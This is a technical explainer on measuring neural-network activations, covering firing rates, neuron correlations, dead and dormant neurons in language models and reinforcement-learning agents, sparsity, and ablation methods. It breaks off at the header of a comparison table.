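# Using activation statistics to monitor neural networks: firing rates, correlations between neurons and signs of failing inputs

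## What activation statistics are and how they are measured

Activation statistics are summaries of the numbers that a neural network computes while it processes its inputs. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word, through many intermediate calculations. Anyone with access to the running network can record the intermediate values and count, average or compare them over thousands of inputs. Researchers use these summaries to find parts of a network that do nothing or that specialise and, more ambitiously, to detect inputs that the network is getting wrong.

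### From neurons to a table of numbers

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, and each number in the output comes from one neuron. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight set during training, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes this sum, called the pre-activation, through a fixed activation function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input.

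The simplest activation function in wide use is ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and the activation is 4. If they are 1 and 4, the sum is 2 − 4 − 1 = −3 and the activation is 0.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of them that most later work on activations uses. Each token starts as a list of numbers. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers), which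 handle each token separately. Every layer reads from this list and adds its output back in, so at any depth the list, called the residual stream, is the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of all earlier layers.

In a language model, "neuron" normally means a unit in the hidden part of a feed-forward layer. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the layer as

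MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the normalised residual stream, σ the activation function, and the W's and b's are learned weights and biases. One row of W_in determines which inputs make a given neuron fire, and one column of W_out is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream. The activation multiplies that vector: a neuron at 3 adds three times as much as the same neuron at 1. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the coordinates of the stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a network with identical behaviour. This gives less reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. Neurons are different, because the activation function acts on each of them separately.

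A program can record activations during an ordinary forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. *Activations*, a tutorial for the Python monitoring tool monitorch, shows the usual method, in which a small function attached to a layer runs each time the layer produces output and marks each value as active or inactive. This doesn't change the network's output. The result is a table with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens through several models, and for the one with 98,304 neurons, the full table would have nearly ten trillion cells. Because the tables get so large, programs usually keep running totals and discard the raw values.

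### Four measurements and a small example

The firing rate of a neuron is the share of inputs, such as tokens or images, on which its activation exceeds a threshold, usually zero. Gurnee and colleagues call this share "activation sparsity", but *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term for the opposite, the tendency of activations to be zero or close to it.

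Average size is the mean activation, or the mean absolute activation if activations can be negative. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) uses the mean absolute activation and excludes padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length. Including these tokens would distort the averages.

Pearson correlation measures whether two neurons rise and fall together. For activations x and y on the same inputs, with means x̄ and ȳ,

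r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

It runs from −1 (one goes up exactly as the other goes down) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1.

The last measurement is the difference between the neuron's mean activation on one set of inputs and its mean on another. The two sets might be French and English text, or questions the model answers correctly and questions it gets wrong.

Here are all four on invented data, with five neurons and ten inputs, of which the network gets the last four wrong.

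| Input | Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | correct | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | correct | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | correct | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | correct | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | correct | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | wrong | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | wrong | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | wrong | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | wrong | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
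| **Firing rate** (above 0) | | 0% | 100% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| **Mean** | | 0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| **Mean, wrong minus correct** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Neuron A is dead on this sample and B is always on. C and D are the correlated pair. Both have a mean of 1, and their deviations from it are 3, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 3, −1, −1, −1 for C and 2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1, 2, −1, 0, −1 for D. The products of matching entries add up to 20, and the squares add up to 26 for C and 18 for D, so r = 20/√468, or about 0.92. A's correlation with any other neuron is undefined because A never varies, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. E averages 0.5 on correct answers and 2.0 on wrong ones.

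With only ten inputs, meaningless patterns can appear. B just alternates between 2 and 3, yet its correlation with E is −0.41. The gap in E may also be due to chance. There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten inputs count as wrong, and 15 of them give E a total at least as high as the one in the table. A gap this large would therefore occur by chance one time in fourteen, and more often if someone checked five neurons and reported only the largest gap.

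### The threshold

B counts as always on only because the threshold is zero. At a threshold of 2, its firing rate drops to 50%, and the rates of C and E drop to 20%.

With ReLU, zero is a natural threshold for counting a neuron as active, because the function outputs exact zeros. This property also leads to a well-known problem called "dying ReLU". *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes how training can move a neuron's weights to a point where its sum is negative for every input, so it always outputs zero and stops contributing to learning. Some published language models contain many neurons that never fire on the text researchers tested them on.

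Most current language models use something else. *Prox* (2026), which deals with skipping unneeded computation, names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the examples. A SwiGLU unit computes two separate weighted sums of the same input, u and g, and outputs

u × SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

SiLU gets close to zero for very negative sums without reaching it. SiLU(3) is 2.86, SiLU(−1) is −0.27 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03. The factor u can also have either sign, so a unit with u = −4 and g = 3 outputs about −11.4. A rule that counts units as on only when their output is above zero would count that unit as off, even though it makes a large contribution to the residual stream.

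Comparing units within a single model shows most clearly how much their design matters. Ge (2026), in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, trained a language model of 1.03 billion parameters with squared-ReLU and SwiGLU units side by side. On the same validation text, 85.75% of the activations in the squared-ReLU units were exactly zero, compared with about 0.00% in the SwiGLU units. A count of exact zeros would therefore show the squared-ReLU units as mostly silent and the SwiGLU units as never silent, because of their formulas and regardless of what the units are doing.

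The observer has to pick a cut-off above which a neuron counts as active. *Detecting and Fixing 'Dead Neurons' in Foundation Models* (2025), a blog post from Neptune, a company that sells experiment-tracking software, uses 0.001 for a small GPT-2 model and describes the number as arbitrary. The results also depended on where activity was measured. Before the activation function, nearly every unit was active on more than 99% of inputs, but after it some were active on only 20%. Neptune then lowered the cut-off when comparing activation functions, to make the differences easier to see. That is fine in a demonstration, but readers need to know both cut-offs to compare two percentages of dead neurons.

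Szatkowski and colleagues set the threshold by its effect on accuracy. For each token, they keep the largest activations until these make up a chosen fraction p of the total absolute size, and set the rest to zero. With activations 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and p = 0.8, they keep the 5 and the 3, so 60% of the units are off. They then find the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps 99% of its original accuracy. This seems a better definition of "effectively off" than a fixed number, though it also makes the result depend on the task. For the language model LLaDA-8B, the tolerable share ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, to 83% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense.

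Small negative values can also affect how well a model works. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) clamped only the negative pre-activations of selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. This raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, much more than doing the same to randomly chosen neurons, and it particularly harmed the model's grammar.

### The sample

Neuron A stayed at zero on ten inputs. How often might it fire in general? If its true firing rate is q and the inputs are independent, the probability of seeing no firing in N inputs is (1 − q)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the silence at 95% confidence:

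q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact form for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect, and the same reasoning applies here. For ten inputs the exact bound is 26%, so A could still fire on about a quarter of all inputs. For a million tokens the bound is three in a million, which still allows 3,000 firings a day if the model processes a billion tokens in that time.

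The confidence level applies to one neuron at a time. If 10,000 neurons each fired at a true rate of exactly 3/N, about 500 of them would stay silent throughout the sample by chance. Smaller samples make it more likely that a neuron that sometimes fires will look dead. The tool monitorch labels a neuron dead when it passes on no information for any example in a training batch, so a neuron labeled dead on a batch of 256 images could still have a firing rate of about 1%.

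The independence assumption is weak for text. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how similar a layer's activations are at two positions a given distance apart. In both Gemma 2 9B and a small model they trained on artificial data, the similarity faded slowly with distance, and more slowly in deep layers. They attribute this to abstract properties such as topic, which hold over long stretches of text. *Priors in Time* (2025) adds that activations become richer at later positions in a text, and that the preceding context accounts for most of their variation. A million tokens from a thousand documents therefore provide less information than a million independent draws. A cautious estimate counts documents instead of tokens, which gives an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the share of documents in which the neuron fires. A larger sample also doesn't help if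 it leaves out the inputs that activate the neuron. For example, a neuron that fires only on Korean will look dead on any amount of English text.

### One neuron, several meanings

If a neuron has a firing rate of 4%, there is often no single thing in the input that occurs 4% of the time. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses the term polysemantic for neurons that fire in response to many unrelated features, where a feature is some property of the input. It gives the example of an image-model neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. The firing rate of such a neuron is the sum of the rates of unrelated features, less any overlap, and its correlation with another neuron may come from only one of those features.

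The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) traces the hypothesis to the discovery of polysemantic neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example in which two neurons store three colours: red as (1, 0), green as (−1/2, √3/2) and blue as (−1/2, −√3/2). The three directions are 120 degrees apart, and the first neuron has a non-zero value for every colour.

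*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a later layer can read the same arrangement. The layer multiplies the stored pair by each colour's direction and applies ReLU. If only green is present, the products are 1 for green and −1/2 for each of the other colours. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the reading is exact. If all three colours are equally present, their pairs add up to (0, 0), the same as when no colour is present. Superposition therefore works when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

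A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features, each stored in its own neuron, and rotate them by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles, so there is no superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) also notes that a network with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but that the converse does not hold. To try to recover the separate features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first.

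### Watching a neuron and switching it off

Neuron E in the table is more active on wrong answers. The recorded activations would be the same whether it causes the errors, responds to hard questions that the network would get wrong anyway, or even prevents some errors.

Ablation can separate them. The experimenter switches the neuron off, or fixes its value, runs the same inputs again and compares the outputs. One common yardstick is the change in accuracy or perplexity. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole next-token distribution before (P) and after (Q):

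KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · ln[ P(token) / Q(token) ]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For example, a model might give three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before ablation, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after. The divergence is then 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085. The top token is the same in both cases, so an accuracy test would have missed the effect.

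An ablation needs a control, because removing any large set of neurons does some damage. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports an example on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The experimenters set 2,672 of its 36,864 feed-forward neurons to zero, choosing those with a close counterpart in another model. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of other neurons, spread over the layers in the same proportions, and repeated the draw five times. Zeroing the chosen neurons did far more damage than zeroing the others.

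Turning a neuron "off" can mean setting it to zero or fixing it at its mean, which is called mean ablation. Setting the always-on neuron B to zero removes a constant 2.5 that later layers probably depend on, whereas fixing it at its mean removes only the variation of 0.5 either way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the two methods on groups of neurons identified as important for particular tasks. The accuracy drops from the two methods had correlations between 0.80 and 0.98, so the choice mostly did not matter in those tests, although the neurons looked less necessary under mean ablation in two Llama models.

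High activity is a poor guide to the effects of ablation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranks neurons by how strongly they fire for a language and, separately, by their estimated effect on the model's errors. The two rankings lead to different conclusions about which languages ablation can selectively damage. Finding no effect from ablating a single neuron is also weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), the effects of individual neurons on reasoning were too small to measure reliably, and scores became reproducible only for groups of around 100. Removing a group had a positive effect in 90% of 50 cases, but the sum of its members' separate effects was negative in every case.

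## Neurons that never fire in the OPT language models

Because ReLU outputs exact zeros, a network's activity can be recorded simply as whether each neuron fired on each token. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) kept this record for Meta's OPT language models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and ignored how large the activations were. They needed only one GPU, even for the largest of these models, because they loaded one layer at a time and left the others in the computer's main memory.

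Most of the results come from a sample of more than 5 million tokens, drawn from Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Hacker News, Reddit and computer code. A small or narrow sample would have inflated the count of dead neurons, so for that count the researchers expanded the sample to more than 20 million tokens, adding sources such as European Parliament proceedings, court opinions and medical abstracts.

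### Where the dead neurons are

In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were "dead", meaning they never fired. Larger OPT models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often. The dead neurons were all in or near the first half of the network. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often.

The 350-million-parameter model did not fit the pattern and had no dead neurons. It normalises the residual stream after each attention and feed-forward block, whereas the other OPT models do so before each block.

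### Token detectors

For each neuron in the first half of the network that does fire, Voita and colleagues counted how many different tokens it takes to account for at least 95% of its firings. In the largest models, one to five tokens were enough for a substantial share of these neurons.

A neuron that fires only on "school" could still miss most occurrences of the word. To count as a token detector, a neuron with one to five triggers therefore has to pass two further tests:

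1. Take the tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time they appear. These are its covered tokens.
2. The covered tokens must together account for at least 95% of the neuron's firings.

For example, suppose a neuron fires 1,000 times, with 600 of the firings on "school" and 370 on "schools", and that it responds to 98% of the occurrences of each. Both tokens are covered and together account for 97% of the firings, so the neuron passes. If it responded to only half of the occurrences of "schools", only "school" would be covered. That token accounts for 60% of the firings, so the neuron would fail. The count leaves out the marker that opens each text, because it causes most of the firings for many neurons.

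The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, a small minority of its roughly 2.4 million feed-forward neurons, though the rule for counting them is strict and leaves out neurons that respond to longer phrases. Each detector usually covers variants of one word, such as "he", "him" and "himself" with and without capital letters. No single layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, because each layer mostly covers tokens that earlier layers do not.

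To see what these neurons add to the residual stream, Voita and colleagues also multiplied each neuron's output vector by the vector for every token in the vocabulary. The neuron raises a token's score as the next word if the product is positive and lowers it if the product is negative. One detector for "weather" raises "patterns" and "conditions", which are plausible next words, and lowers "weather" itself. For over 80% of the token detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron.

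This makes sense because the residual stream starts out representing the current token and has to end up representing a prediction of the next one. The detectors suggest that the network subtracts the current token as well as outweighing it with later additions, which researchers had assumed was the only mechanism. Random vectors would point away from their triggers only about half the time, so 80% is unlikely to be due to chance. However, this evidence comes from the weights. Voita and colleagues did not ablate the detectors, and later layers process what a neuron adds, so its full effect on the output could be different.

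### Neurons that track position

While counting dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. To search for such neurons systematically, they calculated the mutual information between a neuron's firing and the token's position:

I = (1/T) Σ [ f_pos · log(f_pos / f) + (1 − f_pos) · log((1 − f_pos) / (1 − f)) ]

The sum runs over all T = 2,048 positions, f_pos is the neuron's firing rate at one position, and f is its overall firing rate. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between the neuron's on/off probabilities at that position and its overall on/off probabilities. The formula averages this divergence over positions, so it measures how much information the position alone gives about whether the neuron fires.

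A neuron that fires on 30% of tokens at every position scores 0. One that always fires in the first half of the text and never in the second gets the maximum score of ln 2, or about 0.69. Voita and colleagues counted neurons above 0.05 as positional. This cut-off excludes some neurons whose firing depends entirely on position. For example, a neuron that fires at each of the first ten positions and nowhere else scores only about 0.03, because it is off almost all the time and knowing the position removes little uncertainty about whether it fires.

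In the OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, the most common positional neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the position in the text increases. The second layer of the 125M model has ten strong examples, whose active ranges are shifted copies of one another and together cover every position. The larger models have no such oscillating neurons. Their positional neurons follow coarser patterns, such as firing only before or after a certain point.

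Voita and colleagues also trained new 125M models to see where these neurons come from. A model without any built-in position signal still developed positional neurons, but no oscillating ones. With the signal, oscillating neurons were absent after 50,000 and 150,000 training batches but present after 300,000. A neuron that responds to position 500 in any document doesn't recognise a pattern in the text or promote suitable next tokens, so these results complicate the popular description of feed-forward layers as a memory in which each neuron does both.

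### Why the early layers are so quiet

Voita and colleagues explain the dead neurons by how much each layer has to represent. Early layers mostly represent shallow patterns, such as particular words. The number of these patterns is limited, so some can have a neuron each while other neurons go unused. Later layers represent meaning in context, where the possible distinctions far outnumber the neurons, so all of the neurons are used. This would also explain why larger models, which have more neurons per layer, have more dead ones.

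The token detectors fit this account well, since they are in the same part of the network as the dead neurons and are also more common in larger models. The 350M model doesn't fit, because it processes the same kind of text but has no dead neurons. Moving the normalisation step was apparently enough to prevent them.

Other models also vary more than the account would predict. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted dead neurons in the first, middle and last layers of several models:

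| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B) | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These counts hardly changed when Singh and Sajjad rounded the models' weights to 4 bits. The counts confirm the OPT pattern and show that a model without ReLU can share it. The near-zero counts for the SiLU models are harder to interpret. GELU and SiLU rarely output exact zeros, so Singh and Sajjad called a neuron dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. A GELU neuron whose sum is always −2 outputs about −0.05 and counts as dead, while a SiLU neuron with the same sum outputs −0.24 and counts as alive, though it is just as unresponsive. Some of the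 difference between Phi-2 and the models below it may therefore come from this threshold.

Experiments that vary only the training method are more informative. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained a model of about 30 million parameters on short children's stories, using two versions of the Adam optimiser that differ in how they shrink the weights. With AdamW, fewer than 1% of the feed-forward neurons ended up nearly unused. Adam with L2 reached a worse loss and left many more nearly unused, up to 31% in one variant. The stories and the number of neurons were the same, so a shortage of patterns cannot explain the difference.

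Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, traced dead neurons to the update step of Muon, an optimiser that many developers of large language models now use. Muon updates a whole weight matrix at once, after adjusting the update so that its columns are at right angles and have equal length. In the matrices that feed a wide layer, each row belongs to one neuron. With m neurons and n inputs, the squared lengths of the update's rows add up to n and average n/m, but they can differ between neurons. A neuron with a small gradient gets a small update, continues to contribute little, and so gets a small gradient again.

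The theory predicts that narrow layers, which have fewer neurons than inputs, should be safe because the adjustment makes all their rows equally long. Dewulf and colleagues checked this on Laguna-XS.2, a published model trained with Muon. Its first feed-forward layer is wide, and the later layers consist of many small sub-networks. About 28.5% of the neurons in the wide layer were dead, while the narrow sub-networks did not have this problem. In a second published model, Rnj-1, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons were dead, mostly in the first ten layers. When Dewulf and colleagues trained their own models with equal row lengths, the dead neurons disappeared.

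Muon appeared in 2024, two years after OPT, so it cannot have caused OPT's dead neurons. But it does show that training methods can produce the same pattern, with dead neurons concentrated near the input. The mechanism does not explain why early layers have the most dead neurons. Neurons there may have small gradients to begin with because the layer has few patterns to learn, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

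### Could dead neurons respond to rare patterns?

Voita and colleagues acknowledge that a silent neuron might respond to a pattern too rare to appear in their sample. They argue that this would support their account even more, since such a neuron would be reserved for one specific pattern. But if the account fits both neurons that can never fire and those that fire very rarely, the number of dead neurons cannot be evidence for it.

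By the 3/N rule, a neuron that never fires on 20 million tokens could still have a true firing rate of 1.5 in 10 million. At that rate, it would have fired about 27,000 times over the 180 billion tokens of OPT's training data.

Testing the same neurons on very different texts helps to show whether dead neurons are specialists in rare patterns, because changing the type of text should activate some specialists. Dewulf and colleagues tested Rnj-1 on four collections of text, two from the web, one of code and one of mathematics. About 99.8% of the neurons that were dead on one collection were dead on all four. Unlike Voita, they counted a neuron as dead if it had less than 1% of the average share of the updates and an activation size below 5% of its layer's median. Despite the different definition, the high overlap is strong evidence that these neurons are not specialists, at least for anything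 that code, mathematics or web pages would contain.

This may not hold for every network. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports a whole sub-network of a mixture-of-experts model that was dead on one body of text and active on another. Rare use is also a familiar problem with sparse autoencoders. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls counts of dead features from single batches noisy because they often include rare features.

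In Dewulf and colleagues' squared-ReLU model, the neurons that died did so early in training and never recovered, which looks more like an accident than the result of neurons gradually specialising. One could check whether OPT's silent neurons ever fired during training, but Voita and colleagues studied only the finished models.

### Sparsity in newer models

A layer can be mostly inactive without having any dead neurons. Suppose 10 out of 100 neurons fire on each token, so 90% of the activations are zero. The other 90 neurons are dead if the same ten fire every time, but there may be no dead neurons if the ten change from token to token. Recent work mostly reports the share of zeros, usually called activation sparsity, because it determines how much computation or memory a developer could save.

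*BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 92.7% of feed-forward activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a model that uses squared ReLU. The average was at least 91.8% in each of 256 batches. In a smaller model trained for the same paper, the share began at about 50%, as expected when random weights make a sum positive half the time, and rose to 82%, although nothing in the training objective rewarded zeros. These percentages don't measure how many neurons are dead.

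In models without exact zeros in their activations, Szatkowski and colleagues found that the share of activations that can be removed with almost no loss of accuracy tended to rise with model size across the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, in line with the trend in OPT. The larger Gemma 3 models could also lose more activations after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) than before it, so architecture alone does not determine the share. Some developers now plan for sparsity, and Google's Gemma 3n has layers designed to use it.

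Developers can also train a model to produce more zero activations. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used ReLU in a gated design and added an L1 penalty, the average absolute activation multiplied by a small coefficient. Their model with 1.5 billion parameters has 5,632 neurons in each layer. Without the penalty, an average of 911 of these (about 16%) were active on each token. With the recommended coefficient of 0.00002, the average fell to 29 (about 0.5%).

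The number of active neurons varied by token and by layer. It was lowest for fragments of web addresses and word beginnings such as "doesn", which make the next token easy to predict, and highest for informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". The first two layers had the fewest active neurons, but activity then peaked within the first half of the network. In OPT, the whole first half was sparse compared with the second, so OPT's depth pattern does not hold for all models.

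### Do dead neurons waste capacity?

At the recommended penalty, over 30% of the neurons in Cetin and colleagues' model were dead, averaged across layers. They counted a neuron as dead if it did not fire during one training step of about a million tokens, which is a fairly loose definition. The loss on next-token prediction was slightly worse with the penalty, rising from 2.255 to 2.297, but average accuracy on seven reasoning and knowledge tests showed no clear drop, at 46.2% with the penalty and 46.4% without it.

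To test whether the model would have been better if those neurons had worked, Cetin and colleagues revived them. After every training step, they moved the input weights of each dead neuron a tenth of the way towards fresh random values, much as researchers treat dormant neurons in networks that have to keep learning. This left almost no dead neurons. Accuracy rose to 46.6%, while the prediction loss was practically unchanged at 2.298. Having almost a third more of the network available therefore brought little benefit, at least for a model of this size trained on 30 billion tokens.

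Dewulf and colleagues' results look more favourable to reviving neurons. In their 340-million-parameter models, giving every neuron an equal update lowered the loss from 2.591 to 2.561. However, this also changes how healthy neurons learn, so the revived neurons may not account for all of the improvement. In the larger, 1.1-billion-parameter models, the simplest version of the fix had an average benchmark score of 55.5%, slightly below ordinary Muon's 56.0%. Their full method, Aurora, scored 57.2%. Dewulf and colleagues report that both versions eliminate dead neurons, so the gap between 55.5% and 57.2% must have another cause.

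Deleting every dead neuron in OPT-66B would save memory and leave its outputs on all 20 million tokens exactly the same, because dead neurons in a ReLU model already output zero. This doesn't show that Meta could have trained a narrower model to the same standard. Neurons that are inactive at the end of training may have been useful earlier, and a narrower model might develop dead neurons of its own.

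A network with no dead neurons may still not use its neurons fully. A neuron that fires once in 20 million tokens counts as alive, as does one that fires constantly but duplicates its neighbour. High sparsity doesn't show that neurons are unnecessary, either. In LLaDA-8B, Szatkowski and colleagues could remove an average of 68% of activations across tasks, but the removed activations differ from token to token, so every neuron could still be essential to some input.

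## Dormant neurons as a sign that a network is losing the ability to learn

Voita and colleagues counted silent neurons in finished models, where the number may not matter much. In a network that has to keep learning, a rising number may be a sign of loss of plasticity. This means that after long training on changing data or goals, the network learns new tasks more slowly or less well than a freshly initialised one would. Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, in which a network gets worse at its old tasks.

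Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained an image classifier on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to that of a linear model, or lower.

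### The dormancy score

The problem is common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mostly studied DQN agents, which play Atari games by predicting the future reward from each possible action. The network's training targets include its own estimates of later rewards, so they change as it learns, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

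Sokar and colleagues gave each neuron a score, its mean absolute activation divided by the average for its layer:

s_i = mean|h_i| / [ (1/H) Σ_k mean|h_k| ]

Here h_i is the neuron's activation and H is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. The paper describes the scores in a layer as summing to 1, but with this formula their average is 1.

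The five invented neurons in the table near the start have means of 0, 2.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The layer average is 1.12, so the scores are 0, 2.23, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.98, and only A is dormant. If A had output 0.4 on one of the ten inputs, its mean would be 0.04 and its score about 0.035, so it would be dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.025. Sokar and colleagues used both thresholds, and also zero.

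Because the score is relative, a neuron can become dormant even if its own activations stay the same. If B's mean rose from 2.5 to 250, the scores of C, D and E would drop to about 0.02.

### Moving targets

With the threshold at zero, the share of dormant neurons in the DQN agents rose steadily during training. It rose faster in agents that made more weight updates per step of play, and these agents also tended to play worse.

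To find out why neurons become dormant, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on 10,000 pictures. With fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the number rose, with a jump at each shuffle. They also trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games, so the inputs no longer depended on how the agent played. The number of dormant neurons still rose, but it fell when they also fixed the targets. Changing targets seem to matter more than changing inputs.

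Neurons that went dormant mostly stayed that way, and permanently removing them during training did not lower the agents' scores. This ablation confirms that the neurons were contributing nothing, but it can't show whether the agents would have learned more if the neurons had worked.

Sokar and colleagues took a trained network with many dormant neurons and trained it to imitate a better agent. The network got worse over time, while a freshly initialised one kept improving. However, long training also changes a network in other ways, such as the size of its weights, so this comparison doesn't show that dormant neurons caused the difference.

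### Resetting dormant neurons

The remedy, called ReDo (for "recycling dormant neurons"), runs every 1,000 training steps. It estimates the scores on a small batch of inputs and then does two things to each dormant neuron:

1. It draws new random incoming weights, from the same distribution as at the start of training. The neuron can now fire again.
2. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the revived neuron doesn't disturb what the network has learned. Because the neuron fires, training can then adjust these weights.

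Across 17 Atari games, DQN's scores collapsed when Sokar and colleagues raised the number of updates from one per four steps of play to one or two per step. With ReDo, the agents benefited from the extra updates. One ReDo agent used a quarter of the play and the same number of updates as an ordinary DQN agent, and came very close to its score. Making the network two or four times wider helped much less than ReDo and left the percentage of dormant neurons about the same.

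ReDo did not improve the performance of another type of agent, SAC, on four simulated walking tasks. Sokar and colleagues suspected that the network was larger than these tasks needed. When they halved its width on one task, the average return was 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without, but the results varied too much between runs for the difference to be conclusive.

In control experiments, resetting the same number of neurons, chosen either at random or because they were the most active, caused performance to collapse. This shows that resetting useful neurons is harmful, but it doesn't separate the benefit of having fewer dormant neurons from the benefit of adding fresh random weights.

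### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, also resets little-used neurons, but it takes their outgoing weights into account. After each update, it changes a neuron's utility u to

u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w_out|

where h is the current activation and the sum runs over the neuron's outgoing weights. A neuron with activation 3 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and −0.01 contributes 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. One with activation 0.2 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1 contributes 0.4, so it is safer from a reset although its activation is much smaller. The method resets very few neurons, about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512, and leaves new ones alone until they have had time to become useful.

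On the sequence of two-object tasks, continual backpropagation performed best of the methods tested. In another experiment, a network learned 100 image classes, five at a time. By the end, ordinary training was 5 percentage points less accurate than retraining from scratch, while continual backpropagation showed no loss of plasticity and had almost no dead neurons. When Sokar and colleagues chose which neurons to reset using continual backpropagation's utility measure instead of their own score, they got similar results.

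Dohare and colleagues also trained small networks on 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with its pixels scrambled differently. Before each task, they counted a neuron as dead if it output zero on all 2,000 sample images. Up to 25% of neurons were dead after 800 tasks of ordinary training. Over the same tasks, the average weight grew and the effective rank fell. Effective rank measures how many independent patterns a layer's activations contain, so it also falls when neurons duplicate one another.

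The three measures often came apart when Dohare and colleagues tried standard methods on the same tasks:

| Method | Loss of plasticity, compared with ordinary training | Dead neurons | Average weight | Effective rank |
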